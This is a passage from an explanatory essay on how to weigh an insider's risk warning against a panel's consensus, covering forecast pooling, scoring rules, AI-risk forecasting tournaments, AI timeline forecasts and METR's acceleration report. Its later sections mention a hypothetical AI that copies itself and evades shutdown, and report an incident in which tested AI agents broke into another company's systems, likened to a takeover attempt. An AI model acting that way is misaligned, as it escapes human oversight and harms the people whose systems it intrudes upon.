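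McAndrew, Wattanachit and colleagues (2019) reviewed the field in *Aggregating predictions from experts* and found no established theory of how to combine experts' opinions. Neyman reports that the geometric mean has typically beaten the plain average on real forecasts, and that the plain average often beats more elaborate methods. Individuals seldom beat a combined forecast. In *Using prediction polling to harness collective intelligence for disease forecasting*, only six people beat the plain average on the 54 questions compared, and nobody beat the optimised crowd forecast. This is a reason to give little weight to a lone dissenter who has only public information, but it is less relevant when the dissenter has inside information, such as from running the tests.

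### When to act

The company can delay the launch at a cost C and avoid a loss L from an accident. If the accident has probability p without the delay, the expected loss is p × L, so the delay is worth its cost when p is greater than C / L. If the delay costs £1 million and an accident would cost £40 million, the threshold is 1 in 40, or 2.5 per cent. Only the plain average is above it, so whether the company launches depends on which formula its analyst happened to use.

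The choice of method matters only when the precaution costs between about 1 and 3.8 per cent of the loss. A cheaper precaution is worth taking under any of the three figures, and a more expensive one is not worth taking under any of them. The threshold also rises if the precaution is imperfect, so a delay that would prevent only half of the expected harm is worthwhile only if the probability of the loss is above 5 per cent. L has to include harm to people outside the company, which managers may be tempted to leave out. Under this rule, a 1 per cent chance of losing £40 million is no worse than a certain loss of £400,000, so an organisation that the larger loss would destroy should act at a lower probability.

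The comparison also assumes that the pooled figure is calibrated, meaning that when the pool gives 3.9 per cent, accidents follow in about 3.9 per cent of cases. Satopää and Ungar prove that an average of differing forecasts cannot be calibrated even if every individual forecast is; the average is too close to the base rate.

*Algorithmic Expert Aggregation* (Tang and Zhang, 2026) shows how to improve on a plain average of experts' forecasts using records of what each expert says in each kind of case. Suppose a hospital sees three equally common kinds of patient, A, B and C. One doctor cannot tell A from B and gives both a 30 per cent chance of a disease, and C 70 per cent. Another recognises A, at 10 per cent, but gives both B and C 60 per cent. If A's risk is 10 per cent and the average for A and B is 30, B's must be 50. For a patient of kind B, the doctors say 30 and 60, so their plain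 average of 45 is too low. A company with one new system and one dissenter has no such records, so it cannot make this correction.

### When the insider deserves more than one vote in ten

Two people are forecasting whether a coin will come up heads. They know nothing about its bias, so they start at one half. Each then sees one practice flip come up heads and correctly moves to two thirds. Their pooled forecast should stay at two thirds if they watched the same flip, but rise to three quarters if they watched different flips, because together they have then seen two heads. Neyman uses this example to show that you cannot tell from the forecasts alone how to combine them, since both people say two thirds in either case.

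The nine reviewers may likewise have all taken their 1 per cent from one summary of the test results. If so, they count as little more than one source, though nine readers may catch a mistake that one would miss. If the company treats them as a single source, it has two forecasts, 1 per cent and 30 per cent. The plain average is then 15.5 per cent and the geometric mean of odds gives 6.2 per cent, both well above the 2.5 per cent threshold.

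A company can also work backwards from the threshold to find how much weight the insider's estimate needs to make the delay worthwhile. With a plain average, it needs just over 5 per cent of the total, so an equal vote of 10 per cent is more than enough. With the geometric mean, it needs about 25 per cent, so the company has to decide whether the insider deserves two and a half times an equal vote.

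If the insider has seen something new, it makes more sense to weigh that evidence than to count votes. Suppose the insider has a test result that would be ten times as likely if the danger were real as if it were not, which is a likelihood ratio of 10. The nine reviewers' estimate of 1 per cent sums up all the other evidence. Multiplying their odds of 1 to 99 by 10 gives 10 to 99, or a probability of about 9 per cent. Ninety reviewers who had not seen the test result would not change this calculation, because they would have no opinion about it.

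An insider who began at 1 per cent and arrived at 30 must believe that the new evidence has a likelihood ratio of about 42. A listener can reject most of that claim and still have reason to delay, because a ratio of just over 2.5 would be enough to bring the probability up to the threshold. This reason is weaker if the nine then examine the test result and stay at 1 per cent, because they have judged the evidence to be worth almost nothing and the insider no longer knows anything that they don't.

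### Extremizing

When people hold separate evidence, any average of their forecasts is too moderate. Satopää and Ungar describe a group of forecasters who each give an event a 90 per cent chance, based on different evidence. Their combined evidence justifies more than 90 per cent, but the mean and median stay at 90. Extremizing corrects this by moving the pooled forecast further from the probability they started from.

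That starting point should be the base rate. Many forecasters have instead pushed the pooled figure towards 0 or 100 per cent, whichever was nearer, which in effect assumes a base rate of 50 per cent. Satopää and Ungar give the example of a region where it rains on 20 per cent of days. If the average forecast for tomorrow is 30 per cent, the forecasters have seen signs of rain, so the correction should raise the figure rather than push it towards zero.

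Neyman gives a general formula in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds:

pooled log-odds = b + w₁(x₁ − b) + w₂(x₂ − b) + … + w₁₀(x₁₀ − b)

Here b is the log-odds of the base rate, each x is the log-odds of one person's forecast, and each w is that person's weight. Weights of one tenth give the ordinary geometric mean. Weights of 1 give exactly the right answer if the ten people's evidence is independent once the outcome is fixed. Real experts' evidence usually overlaps, and Neyman cites research in which weights adding up to 2 worked well on real forecasts. For the nine reviewers and the insider, the formula gives:

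| Base rate | Weights adding up to 2 | Weights of 1 each |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.02% | Practically zero |
| 5% | 0.4% | About 1 in 7 million |
| 1% | 2.1% | 30% |

When nine forecasters put a risk at 1 per cent and an insider puts it much higher, the right group forecast depends on the base rate. If the base rate is 1 per cent, the nine have learned nothing that moved them, and only the insider has evidence. If it is 5 per cent, each of the nine has found some reassuring evidence, and if those nine pieces of evidence are separate, together they easily outweigh the insider's. Extremizing, which moves the combined forecast further from the base rate, helps only if the person doing it has a good idea of the base rate and of how far the evidence overlaps. If all nine have read the same summary, giving each forecast a weight of 1 would count that summary nine times.

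### Pooling without knowing who knows what

Often the person who pools the forecasts knows neither of these things. In *Robust Forecast Aggregation*, Arieli, Babichenko and Smorodinsky (2018) measured how badly a pooling rule can then do by comparing its squared error with that of someone who has all the evidence and knows how the pieces are related. They called the largest possible gap the rule's regret. Always answering 50 per cent has a regret of 0.25, and if the pieces of evidence can be related in any way at all, no rule can guarantee a lower regret.

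Two facts that are useless separately can settle a question when combined. Suppose an engineer knows which of two batches of valves is faulty, and a storekeeper knows which batch went into the plant. If neither knows what the other knows, each will put the chance that the plant has faulty valves at 50 per cent. No formula can recover the answer from those two forecasts, but the engineer and the storekeeper could work it out by talking for a minute.

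Arieli and colleagues then considered two experts, one of whom knows everything the other knows and more. This resembles an insider facing an outside reviewer, except that the person combining the forecasts doesn't know which expert is better informed. The plain average has a regret of 0.0625, compared with 0.0225 for the best possible rule. Following whichever expert is more certain does worse than the average, with a regret of at least 0.0714. In one of their cases, the less informed expert says 20 per cent and the better informed one says 70, so this rule follows the less informed expert because 20 is further from 50. Likewise, a forecast of 1 per cent sounds more certain than one of 30 per cent but may come from someone who knows less.

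A larger panel does not necessarily help. When many experts each hold a separate piece of the same kind of evidence, a pooler who knows the base rate can combine their forecasts perfectly, but if the pooler doesn't know it, the regret rises back towards 0.25.

Neyman and Roughgarden (2022) reached more encouraging results in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* They ruled out cases like the valves by assuming diminishing returns, so that each further piece of evidence adds less for someone who already has a lot. With five experts, trusting one at random then guarantees 20 per cent of the possible improvement over the base rate, and averaging all five guarantees about 34 per cent. A pooler who knows the base rate can guarantee about 41 per cent by extremizing the average, which means moving it further from the base rate. The recommended factor for multiplying that distance grows with the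 number of experts towards about 1.7. At that factor, and with a base rate of 1 per cent, the average of 3.9 per cent in the running example would become about 6 per cent.

These guarantees assume that every expert draws the correct conclusion from the evidence. Real insiders and reviewers may not, and the guarantees do not apply when an insider has misread a test.

### Cooke's calibration questions

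One way to decide how much weight each expert deserves is to test them all. The best-known method is the classical model, developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke. The organiser collects calibration questions from the same field, whose answers the organiser knows or will soon learn but the experts do not know. For each quantity, an expert typically gives low, middle and high figures, with a 90 per cent chance that the true value lies between the low and the high. The organiser then gives more weight to experts whose ranges contained the true value about 90 per cent of the time. Experts also earn weight for narrow ranges, since anyone can capture the true value with a wide enough range. As McAndrew and colleagues describe, experts who score below a threshold set by the user get no weight.

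An expert who gives 90 per cent ranges for 20 questions should have about 18 true values inside them. One who has only ten is badly overconfident, because a well-calibrated expert would do that poorly less than once in 100,000 attempts. Suppose seven of the nine reviewers fail in this way and get no weight, while the insider gets 40 per cent and the two remaining reviewers get 30 per cent each. If the insider's estimate is 30 per cent and the reviewers' is 1 per cent, the pooled forecast is 0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × 1, or 12.6 per cent. If the insider had failed instead, the pooled forecast would be 1 per cent, because only reviewers' estimates would count.

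The exam measures how well people judge their own uncertainty. An insider whose advantage is one alarming test result may have no special skill at this and could fail despite knowing the most important fact. The weights also do not correct for shared evidence, since nine well-calibrated people who read the same summary can all pass. The exam is useful only to the extent that its questions resemble the real one, and skill at forecasting component failures may not carry over to an accident of a kind that has never happened. The gains from weighting experts by past performance are also usually small. McAndrew and colleagues describe them as marginal compared with equal weights, and Ban and Mansour found the same for stock analysts.

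### The "surprisingly popular" answer

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposed a method that needs no track record. The organiser asks each person for their own answer and a prediction of what share of the others will give each answer. The organiser averages the predictions and picks the answer that more people gave than the group had predicted.

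One example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because it is a large and famous city. A minority say no, probably because they know that the capital is Harrisburg. Suppose 60 per cent say yes. The yes voters assume that nearly everyone agrees with them, and the no voters expect to be outnumbered. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) works through an ideal version in which the yes voters predict 90 per cent for yes and the no voters predict 60. The average prediction is then 78 per cent. Only 60 per cent actually said yes, so "no", the correct answer, is more popular than predicted, or "surprisingly popular".

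Prelec and colleagues also proved that confidence cannot replace the second question. They constructed two cases with identical votes and confidence but opposite correct answers, so no formula that uses only votes and confidence could get both right, even if every voter reasoned perfectly. The median, the geometric mean and the plain average all have this limitation.

The method made 21 per cent fewer errors than a majority vote across 490 test items, which covered state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions that dermatologists judged benign or malignant, and the prices of artworks. The reduction was 48 per cent on state capitals but only 14 per cent on general knowledge, where most of the predictions were close to an even split and so left the method little chance to overturn the majority.

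The artworks are the closest parallel to a risk panel. Art professionals know that expensive works are rare, so they lean towards a low price for an unfamiliar picture. When shown a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30 per cent chance of placing it above $30,000, but the majority of the panel did so only 10 per cent of the time. Each voter had already allowed for the rarity of expensive works, so the vote counted that fact repeatedly. The same may happen with reviewers who all start out believing that serious accidents are rare. In the art study, the method in effect accepted a high price once about 25 per cent of the panel had voted for it.

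With ten people and one dissenter, however, the method can easily go wrong. Suppose the company asks whether the chance of an accident is above 2.5 per cent. The insider says yes and predicts that 20 per cent will agree. The other nine say no and predict 2 per cent for yes. The actual share is 10 per cent, above the average prediction of 3.8, so "yes" wins. It would also have won if the insider had been a crank, since even one dissenter in ten is more than people predict when they expect almost no dissent. *The Surprising Effectiveness of SP Voting with Partial Preferences* (2024) notes that the proof that the method finds the truth applies to very large crowds. In a large crowd, stray errors become predictable and people can allow for them.

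The organiser would also have to ask before the insider's objection became public. Once everybody has heard it, they will predict that one in ten will dissent, and the answer will no longer be surprisingly popular. People can cheat by predicting a low vote for the answer they want to win. Prelec and colleagues suggest discouraging this with a payment scheme, the Bayesian truth serum, that rewards both surprisingly popular answers and accurate predictions of other people's answers.

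In *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020) observed that the method had seen limited use in predicting future events, and ran three studies, on American football, the 2018 US midterm elections and basketball. Millions of people follow these subjects, but with a new kind of accident, people have much less common knowledge from which to predict what their colleagues will say. No method of counting votes can supply relevant evidence that nobody has.

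### Doubt about the argument itself

So far the nine reviewers' 1 per cent has been a matter of judgement. The low figure may instead come from a calculation, and the dissenter may be saying that the calculation is wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010) deal with this in *Probing the Improbable*. They argue that an expert who calculates a tiny risk has really calculated the risk on the assumption that the argument is sound. The theory behind it, the model or the arithmetic may be faulty. The full probability is

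P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

where X is the disaster, A means that the argument is sound, and the upright bar means "given".

Suppose a company's safety claim puts the risk of a disaster at one in a million. A dissenter shows that there is a 5 per cent chance that the argument is flawed, and that the risk would be 2 per cent if it were. The total risk is then 0.000001 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 0.05, or about one in a thousand. Nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw, so refining the company's estimate to one in a billion would lower the total by only about 0.1 per cent. The dissent raises the most that a precaution could be worth from a millionth of the loss to about a thousandth.

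Ord and colleagues applied this reasoning to the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva that some people feared could destroy the Earth. They concluded that the risks were larger than the official estimates but could still be very small.

Nobody can prove that an argument is free of mistakes, so a doubter can always claim some chance of a flaw. But to use the formula, the doubter has to give reasons for both the chance of a flaw and the risk if there is one. A 5 per cent chance of a flaw cannot raise the total much above 5 per cent, even if disaster is certain once the argument fails. Disaster usually isn't certain, because a bad argument that something is safe is not evidence that it is dangerous. If someone finds an error in a proof that a new kettle will not explode, the estimated risk returns to that of ordinary kettles, which is low.

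A base rate can often supply the estimate to use if an argument is flawed. NASA management put the risk of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000. Someone who thought their argument had only a 10 per cent chance of being flawed, and would use Feynman's 1 in 50 if it was, would have put the risk at about 1 in 500. Even that mild doubt makes the estimate two hundred times management's.

Dissenters also have to apply the formula to their own arguments. If there is an even chance that the insider's argument for a 30 per cent risk is flawed, and the risk would be 1 per cent in that case, the total risk is 15.5 per cent. A record of safe use can also reduce doubt about the company's safety argument. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that this argument is flawed, in which case each use would carry a 2 per cent risk of harm, but the company has already used the same kind of system 100 times without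 harm. If the argument were flawed, there would have been only a 13 per cent chance of such a record. The chance of a flaw therefore falls to about 0.7 per cent, and the total risk to about 1 in 7,000.

The objection is strongest for dangers with no comparable cases and no record. Two people may agree that an argument has a 5 per cent chance of being flawed, but disagree about whether the risk, if it is flawed, is 2 per cent or one in a million. Their totals will differ by a factor of about a thousand. They can use the formula to find which number they disagree about, but not to settle who is right.

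It also shows what a company would have to do to justify a figure as low as one in a million. Refining a single argument will not be enough, but a second argument can help a great deal if it could hold when the first one fails. If each has a 5 per cent chance of being flawed and the flaws are unrelated, both fail in only 0.25 per cent of cases, and the total risk falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 20,000. If the two arguments depend on the same assumption, much of this gain disappears. Thiokol's second O-ring was a weak backup for this reason, since it was made of the same rubber as the first and was just as cold.

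## How can warnings about unprecedented harm be scored?

Cooke's calibration questions, like any other track record, depend on a fair way of marking probability forecasts. Forecasters mostly use one of two scores. If p is the stated probability, and o is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it does not, they are:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Log loss = −ln(p) if the event happens, and −ln(1 − p) if it does not

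The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the Brier score in 1950. Log loss is also called the logarithmic score. Each score is an average over all of a person's forecasts, and lower is better. Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe. Someone who believes the probability of an event is p but states a probability of q has an expected Brier score of (p − q)² + p(1 − p), which is lowest when q equals p.

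### Two scores, two winners

Suppose an expert panel and a dissenter both estimate the probability of each of ten comparable dangers, one of which occurs. The dissenter says 20 per cent every time, and the panel's median is always 1 per cent.

| | Dissenter (20%) | Panel (1%) |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score for each danger that did not occur | 0.0400 | 0.0001 |
| Brier score for the one that did | 0.6400 | 0.9801 |
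| **Average Brier score** | **0.100** | **0.098** |
| Log loss for each danger that did not occur | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Log loss for the one that did | 1.61 | 4.61 |
| **Average log loss** | **0.36** | **0.47** |

The danger was real in 10 per cent of cases. The panel's estimate was nine percentage points too low and the dissenter's was ten too high, so the panel scores slightly better on the Brier score, which depends on the error in percentage points. The dissenter scores better on log loss, which depends more on ratios, because the panel's estimate was too low by a factor of ten and the dissenter's was too high by a factor of two.

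The choice between the Brier score and log loss matters more as the harm gets rarer. If the true chance is 1 per cent and a forecaster says one in a million, the mistake adds only 0.0001 to the expected Brier score. Saying 60 per cent when the true chance is 50 adds a hundred times as much. A forecaster could therefore dismiss every rare disaster and still have an excellent Brier score. The one-in-a-million mistake adds about 0.08 to the expected log loss, four times as much as the other mistake. But under log loss a single surprise can outweigh years of good forecasts, and anyone who gives a zero chance to something that then happens gets an infinite penalty.

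A difference in log loss can also be converted into a likelihood ratio. The dissenter's total over the ten cases is 1.08 lower than the panel's, so the results were about 2.9 times (e^1.08) as probable on the dissenter's figures as on the panel's, which is weak evidence in the dissenter's favor. The panel would have scored better on both measures if none of the ten dangers had occurred, and the dissenter would have if two had.

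Neither score includes the cost of precautions. If a precaution always works and costs 5 per cent of the loss it prevents, someone who believed the dissenter would pay for it ten times, at a total cost of half a loss, while someone who believed the panel would never pay and would suffer one whole loss. At 15 per cent, believing the dissenter would cost one and a half losses, so believing the panel would have been cheaper.

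### Why a quiet night proves so little

In *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, a boy tells his village there is a 5 per cent chance of a wolf. No wolf comes, and the villagers call him an alarmist. When he gives a third warning, they all stay in bed and a wolf eats them.

Suppose a sceptic in the village had put the chance of a wolf on any given night at 0.1 per cent, against the boy's 5 per cent. A night without a wolf then has a probability of 95 per cent on the boy's estimate and 99.9 per cent on the sceptic's, a likelihood ratio of only 1.05 in the sceptic's favour. A villager who began evenly split between them should now favour the sceptic by 51 to 49. Forty-six quiet nights in a row would be needed to favour the sceptic by ten to one, while a single wolf would favour the boy by fifty to one.

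A reader commenting on the parable distinguished a boy who says each day that a wolf might come from one who shouts "wolf" whenever he thinks the chance is above 5 per cent. Villagers would understandably ignore the shouting, as people ignore oversensitive car alarms. Insiders who want credit for having given a low probability have to state that probability when they give the warning.

### Questions that nobody will be able to mark

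Forecasts of human extinction cannot be scored in this way, because nobody would be left to score them if extinction happened. A prize could be paid only if people survived, so forecasters would do best by answering zero whatever they believed, and the scoring rule would no longer be proper. Extinction can also happen at most once, so nobody can collect ten comparable cases. Many of these forecasts run to 2100, by which time most of the people who made them will be dead.

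One substitute is a nearer-term indicator, such as how much AI speeds up AI research. It helps only if the two camps expect different results. Conditional questions then connect the indicator to the distant harm. Suppose a dissenter and a sceptic consider whether, by 2030, independent testers will find an AI system that can copy itself and evade shutdown:

| | Chance of the finding | Catastrophe by 2100 if they find it | Catastrophe by 2100 if they do not | Overall |
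|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dissenter | 40% | 35% | 10% | 20% |
| Sceptic | 20% | 3% | 0.5% | 1% |

In 2030 somebody can score the first column and hold both people to the revised estimates they promised. The finding would still leave them 32 percentage points apart, up from 19 at the start, because the sceptic's estimate would triple but the dissenter's would rise by more percentage points.

Karger, Monrad and colleagues proposed another substitute in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021). An organiser puts the same unanswerable question to separate groups and rewards people for predicting the other group's median forecast. If everyone expects the other group to think carefully, the best strategy is to think carefully too. In an experiment with questions that did have answers, this worked about as well as scoring people on the truth. But it is a poor way to hear from insiders, because someone who has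 seen an alarming test result, and knows that the other group has not, will score best by keeping quiet and predicting the usual 1 per cent.

Structured disagreement brings the camps together to find out why they differ. The Forecasting Research Institute, a research nonprofit that works with the psychologist Philip Tetlock, did this with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. After eight weeks of reading and argument, the worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 was 20 per cent, and the sceptics' was 0.12 per cent. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reported that neither side had moved much. The researchers also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and bring the sides closer. The best one, which resembled the question in the table, could be expected to close only about 5 per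 cent of the gap.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The institute's largest study of such forecasts ran from June to October 2022. It had 169 participants, of whom 89 were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments, and 80 were experts, mostly in particular dangers such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. They forecast alone, then in teams, and had incentives to write arguments that would persuade others. For the long-run questions the organisers used reciprocal scoring. Catastrophe meant the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left alive. The median forecasts for 2100 were:

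| | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.1% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

The experts in the last two rows are the AI specialists. Months of argument did little to narrow the gaps. A researcher who estimates a 3 per cent chance of extinction from AI therefore agrees with one group's consensus but differs from the other's by a factor of eight.

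By 2025 the institute could score 38 of the shorter-run questions. It reported in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* that superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate overall, and that accuracy had no clear relationship with how high a person had estimated the long-run risks to be.

The AI questions were a partial exception. On four of them, about test scores and a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and the experts had given them 24.6 per cent. For the gold medal, which AI systems reached in July 2025, the figures were 2.3 and 8.6 per cent. The experts, who were the more worried group, were less wrong about AI, but both groups had expected much slower progress. Because the four questions all reflect one trend, the experts'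 better forecasts on them are closer to one success than to four.

The institute now runs a standing panel, which began in 2025 with 339 experts and 60 superforecasters. In April and May 2026 it surveyed them about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. According to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert saw an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming it arrives by then, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The institute has said that recent test results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. These dates are forecasts of capability, so people who accept them can still disagree about how large the danger is.

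### Daniel Kokotajlo's written record

Few dissenters have made as many checkable predictions as Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who quit in 2024 and refused to sign the company's exit agreement. In 2021, before he joined OpenAI, he published "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year account of how AI would develop. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, he got nearly everything right, and a reader who missed the date could mistake the post for a slightly garbled history. The article lists three errors. He predicted that the United States would restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and that AI would beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. He also expected a rise in AI-generated propaganda that did not come.

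Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, was by then a volunteer on Kokotajlo's next project, so he was a sympathetic grader. The post was also a story without a probability for each event, so neither the Brier score nor log loss applies. People went back to it because it had turned out well, so Denrell and Fang's warning about forecasters who become known for a hit applies, although a long run of detailed predictions is harder to get right by luck than one bold prediction.

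The next project was *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, AI systems take over much of AI research during 2027, surpass human ability around the middle of that year in an "intelligence explosion", and reach superintelligence by early 2028. Early in 2026 the group graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, a figure it later revised. At 65 per cent of the predicted pace, events that the scenario places in mid-2027 would happen in the second half of 2028. The graders, including Kokotajlo, had written the scenario themselves. Their unflattering result suggests that they were trying to be fair, but an outsider might have chosen different measures.

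Kokotajlo has also kept changing his forecast. In January 2026, HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), citing The Guardian, reported that he and his co-authors now expected AI to write code autonomously in the early 2030s and tentatively expected superintelligence in 2034. He wrote that progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario. By April, in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) had moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. They define this as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for the work. They had found that the length of task AI could complete was doubling about every four months, faster than they had assumed, and a new Anthropic model had impressed Kokotajlo.

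Revising a forecast when the evidence changes is good practice, but it makes scoring harder. A person who has named 2027, the early 2030s and 2028 can claim success whatever happens. The fair solution is to weight each version's score by how long it stood, so that early mistakes and later corrections both count. Suppose somebody spends six months giving an event a 60 per cent chance of happening by a deadline, then gives it 20 per cent for the next eighteen months. If the event does not happen, the average Brier score is (6 × 0.36 + 18 × 0.04) / 24, or 0.12.

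### METR's report and the forecasts that followed

In November 2026 METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a measurement of the indicator that Kokotajlo's forecasts depend on most. METR had spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its researchers saw test scores for unreleased models, data on computing and staff, and internal surveys, and they interviewed about 15 employees.

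According to the Infobae article *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of test scores, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused this, and guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. In informal polls, staff said that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, but METR treated those answers as very weak evidence.

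Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Most of the tests have clear right answers, so they may be a poor guide to messier work.

Outsiders cannot verify much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of the conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly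 freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics doubt whether it can act as a check on a company that decides how much METR may see. METR had temporary access to evidence that the public cannot see, so the public has to take much of the report on trust, as it would an insider's testimony.

Within days, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred from METR's figures that AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In August Kokotajlo had put the chance of a "superhuman AI researcher" before 2029 at 50 per cent. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. On 10 November he and his colleagues all forecast that AI would probably reach that point in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They put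 the chance that AI could automate all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35 and 65 per cent.

Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Eli Lifland's median forecast for when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive moved from about 2030 to 2027, and that Kokotajlo had given only about a 4 per cent chance to an acceleration like the one METR found. If METR is right, Kokotajlo, the best-known advocate of short timelines, had underestimated the speed-up. Mowshowitz thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is slightly less likely than not, and that some people have overreacted. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* he argues that those who changed their minds should have listened to the companies' staff earlier.

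Ramez Naam, a technologist and author, thinks the forecasters are relying on the wrong measurements. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he compares their projections with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. Between June and October, the length of task that OpenAI's systems could complete 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly than *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's earlier tests implied. He could make little use of data from Anthropic, the company METR had studied, because it had not released the same detail.

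OpenAI's figures give some support to both sides. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that between March and October the success rate of the company's agents rose from 23 to 46 per cent on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. That is rapid improvement, but the agents still failed at most of the longer tasks, and OpenAI describes people as central to the work. Test scores could be improving twice as fast at one company while agents at another still struggle with a day's work. The two sides disagree about how soon progress on tests will lead to agents that no longer fail at work of that length.

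Waiting will provide a much stronger test of the new forecasts than of the boy's 5 per cent. Suppose "probably in 2027" means 60 per cent, and a sceptic says 5 per cent. If the superhuman researcher has not arrived by the end of that year, the likelihood ratio is 95 to 40, or about 2.4 in the sceptic's favour. If it has arrived, the ratio is 12 in the forecasters' favour. Mowshowitz expects critics to treat an uneventful 2027 as proof that the worried were never worth hearing, and he argues that they should lose some credibility but not all of it. On these figures he is right, although a ratio of 2.4 is enough to move an undecided listener to about 70 per cent confidence in the sceptic. The forecast also no longer applies if companies deliberately slow down. Someone should therefore define what counts as a deliberate slowdown before the end of 2027, or the forecasters will be able to claim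 that an ordinary delay was deliberate.

### From capability to danger

Even a perfect record on these questions would be a record about what AI systems can do. The warning that matters most is about what happens to people as a result. One way to see the connection is to split the estimate in two:

chance of disaster = chance that the capability arrives × chance of disaster if it does

The formula leaves out disasters that do not require the capability. Suppose a dissenter gives the capability a 70 per cent chance of arriving and disaster a 30 per cent chance if it does, which makes the overall risk 21 per cent. A panel gives 10 per cent for each, which makes 1 per cent. If the capability then arrives, the dissenter's estimate of disaster rises to 30 per cent and the panel's to 10 per cent. The panel's estimate has risen tenfold because the dissenter was right about the technology, and the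 two estimates now differ by a factor of three instead of 21. The capability's arrival does not show which of these estimates is better.

That is a good reason to give some trust to forecasters who have been accurate about capabilities. Many people dismiss warnings about AI because they think the relevant systems are decades away, and that argument fails if the systems appear. A forecaster who has been right about the technology may also understand it better, and so see more clearly how it could go wrong. Mowshowitz goes further and calls the record of the people now worried about AI "shockingly accurate", but he is one of them and offers no count. The tournament's wider comparison found no such advantage.

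The case against is that the second factor depends heavily on other things, such as whether AI systems pursue goals their makers did not intend and whether safeguards hold. Kokotajlo's 2021 post is a small example. AI mastered Diplomacy three years sooner than he expected, but the wave of propaganda he predicted did not arrive. METR also judged capability and risk separately in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

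A dissenter's forecasts of capability should therefore count heavily towards the first factor and only a little towards the second. To earn trust on the second, a dissenter needs to forecast signs of danger. Paul Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, suggests some signs that could be forecast. Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking for himself, puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. Part of his evidence is an incident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He thinks the incident unfolded almost as a takeover attempt would, except that the agents did not treat people as obstacles and did not aim to take over completely. He and his critics could now forecast how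 likely testers are, by the end of 2027, to see agents that treat people as obstacles or aim to take over completely.

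## Why do insiders keep doubts to themselves, and what brings them out?

Thiokol's engineers argued against launching Challenger the night before the launch, but none of them spoke up when asked at the end of the discussion. Other insiders never mention their doubts to anyone who could act on them, and psychologists have used experiments, interviews and surveys to find out why.

### One person against a unanimous group

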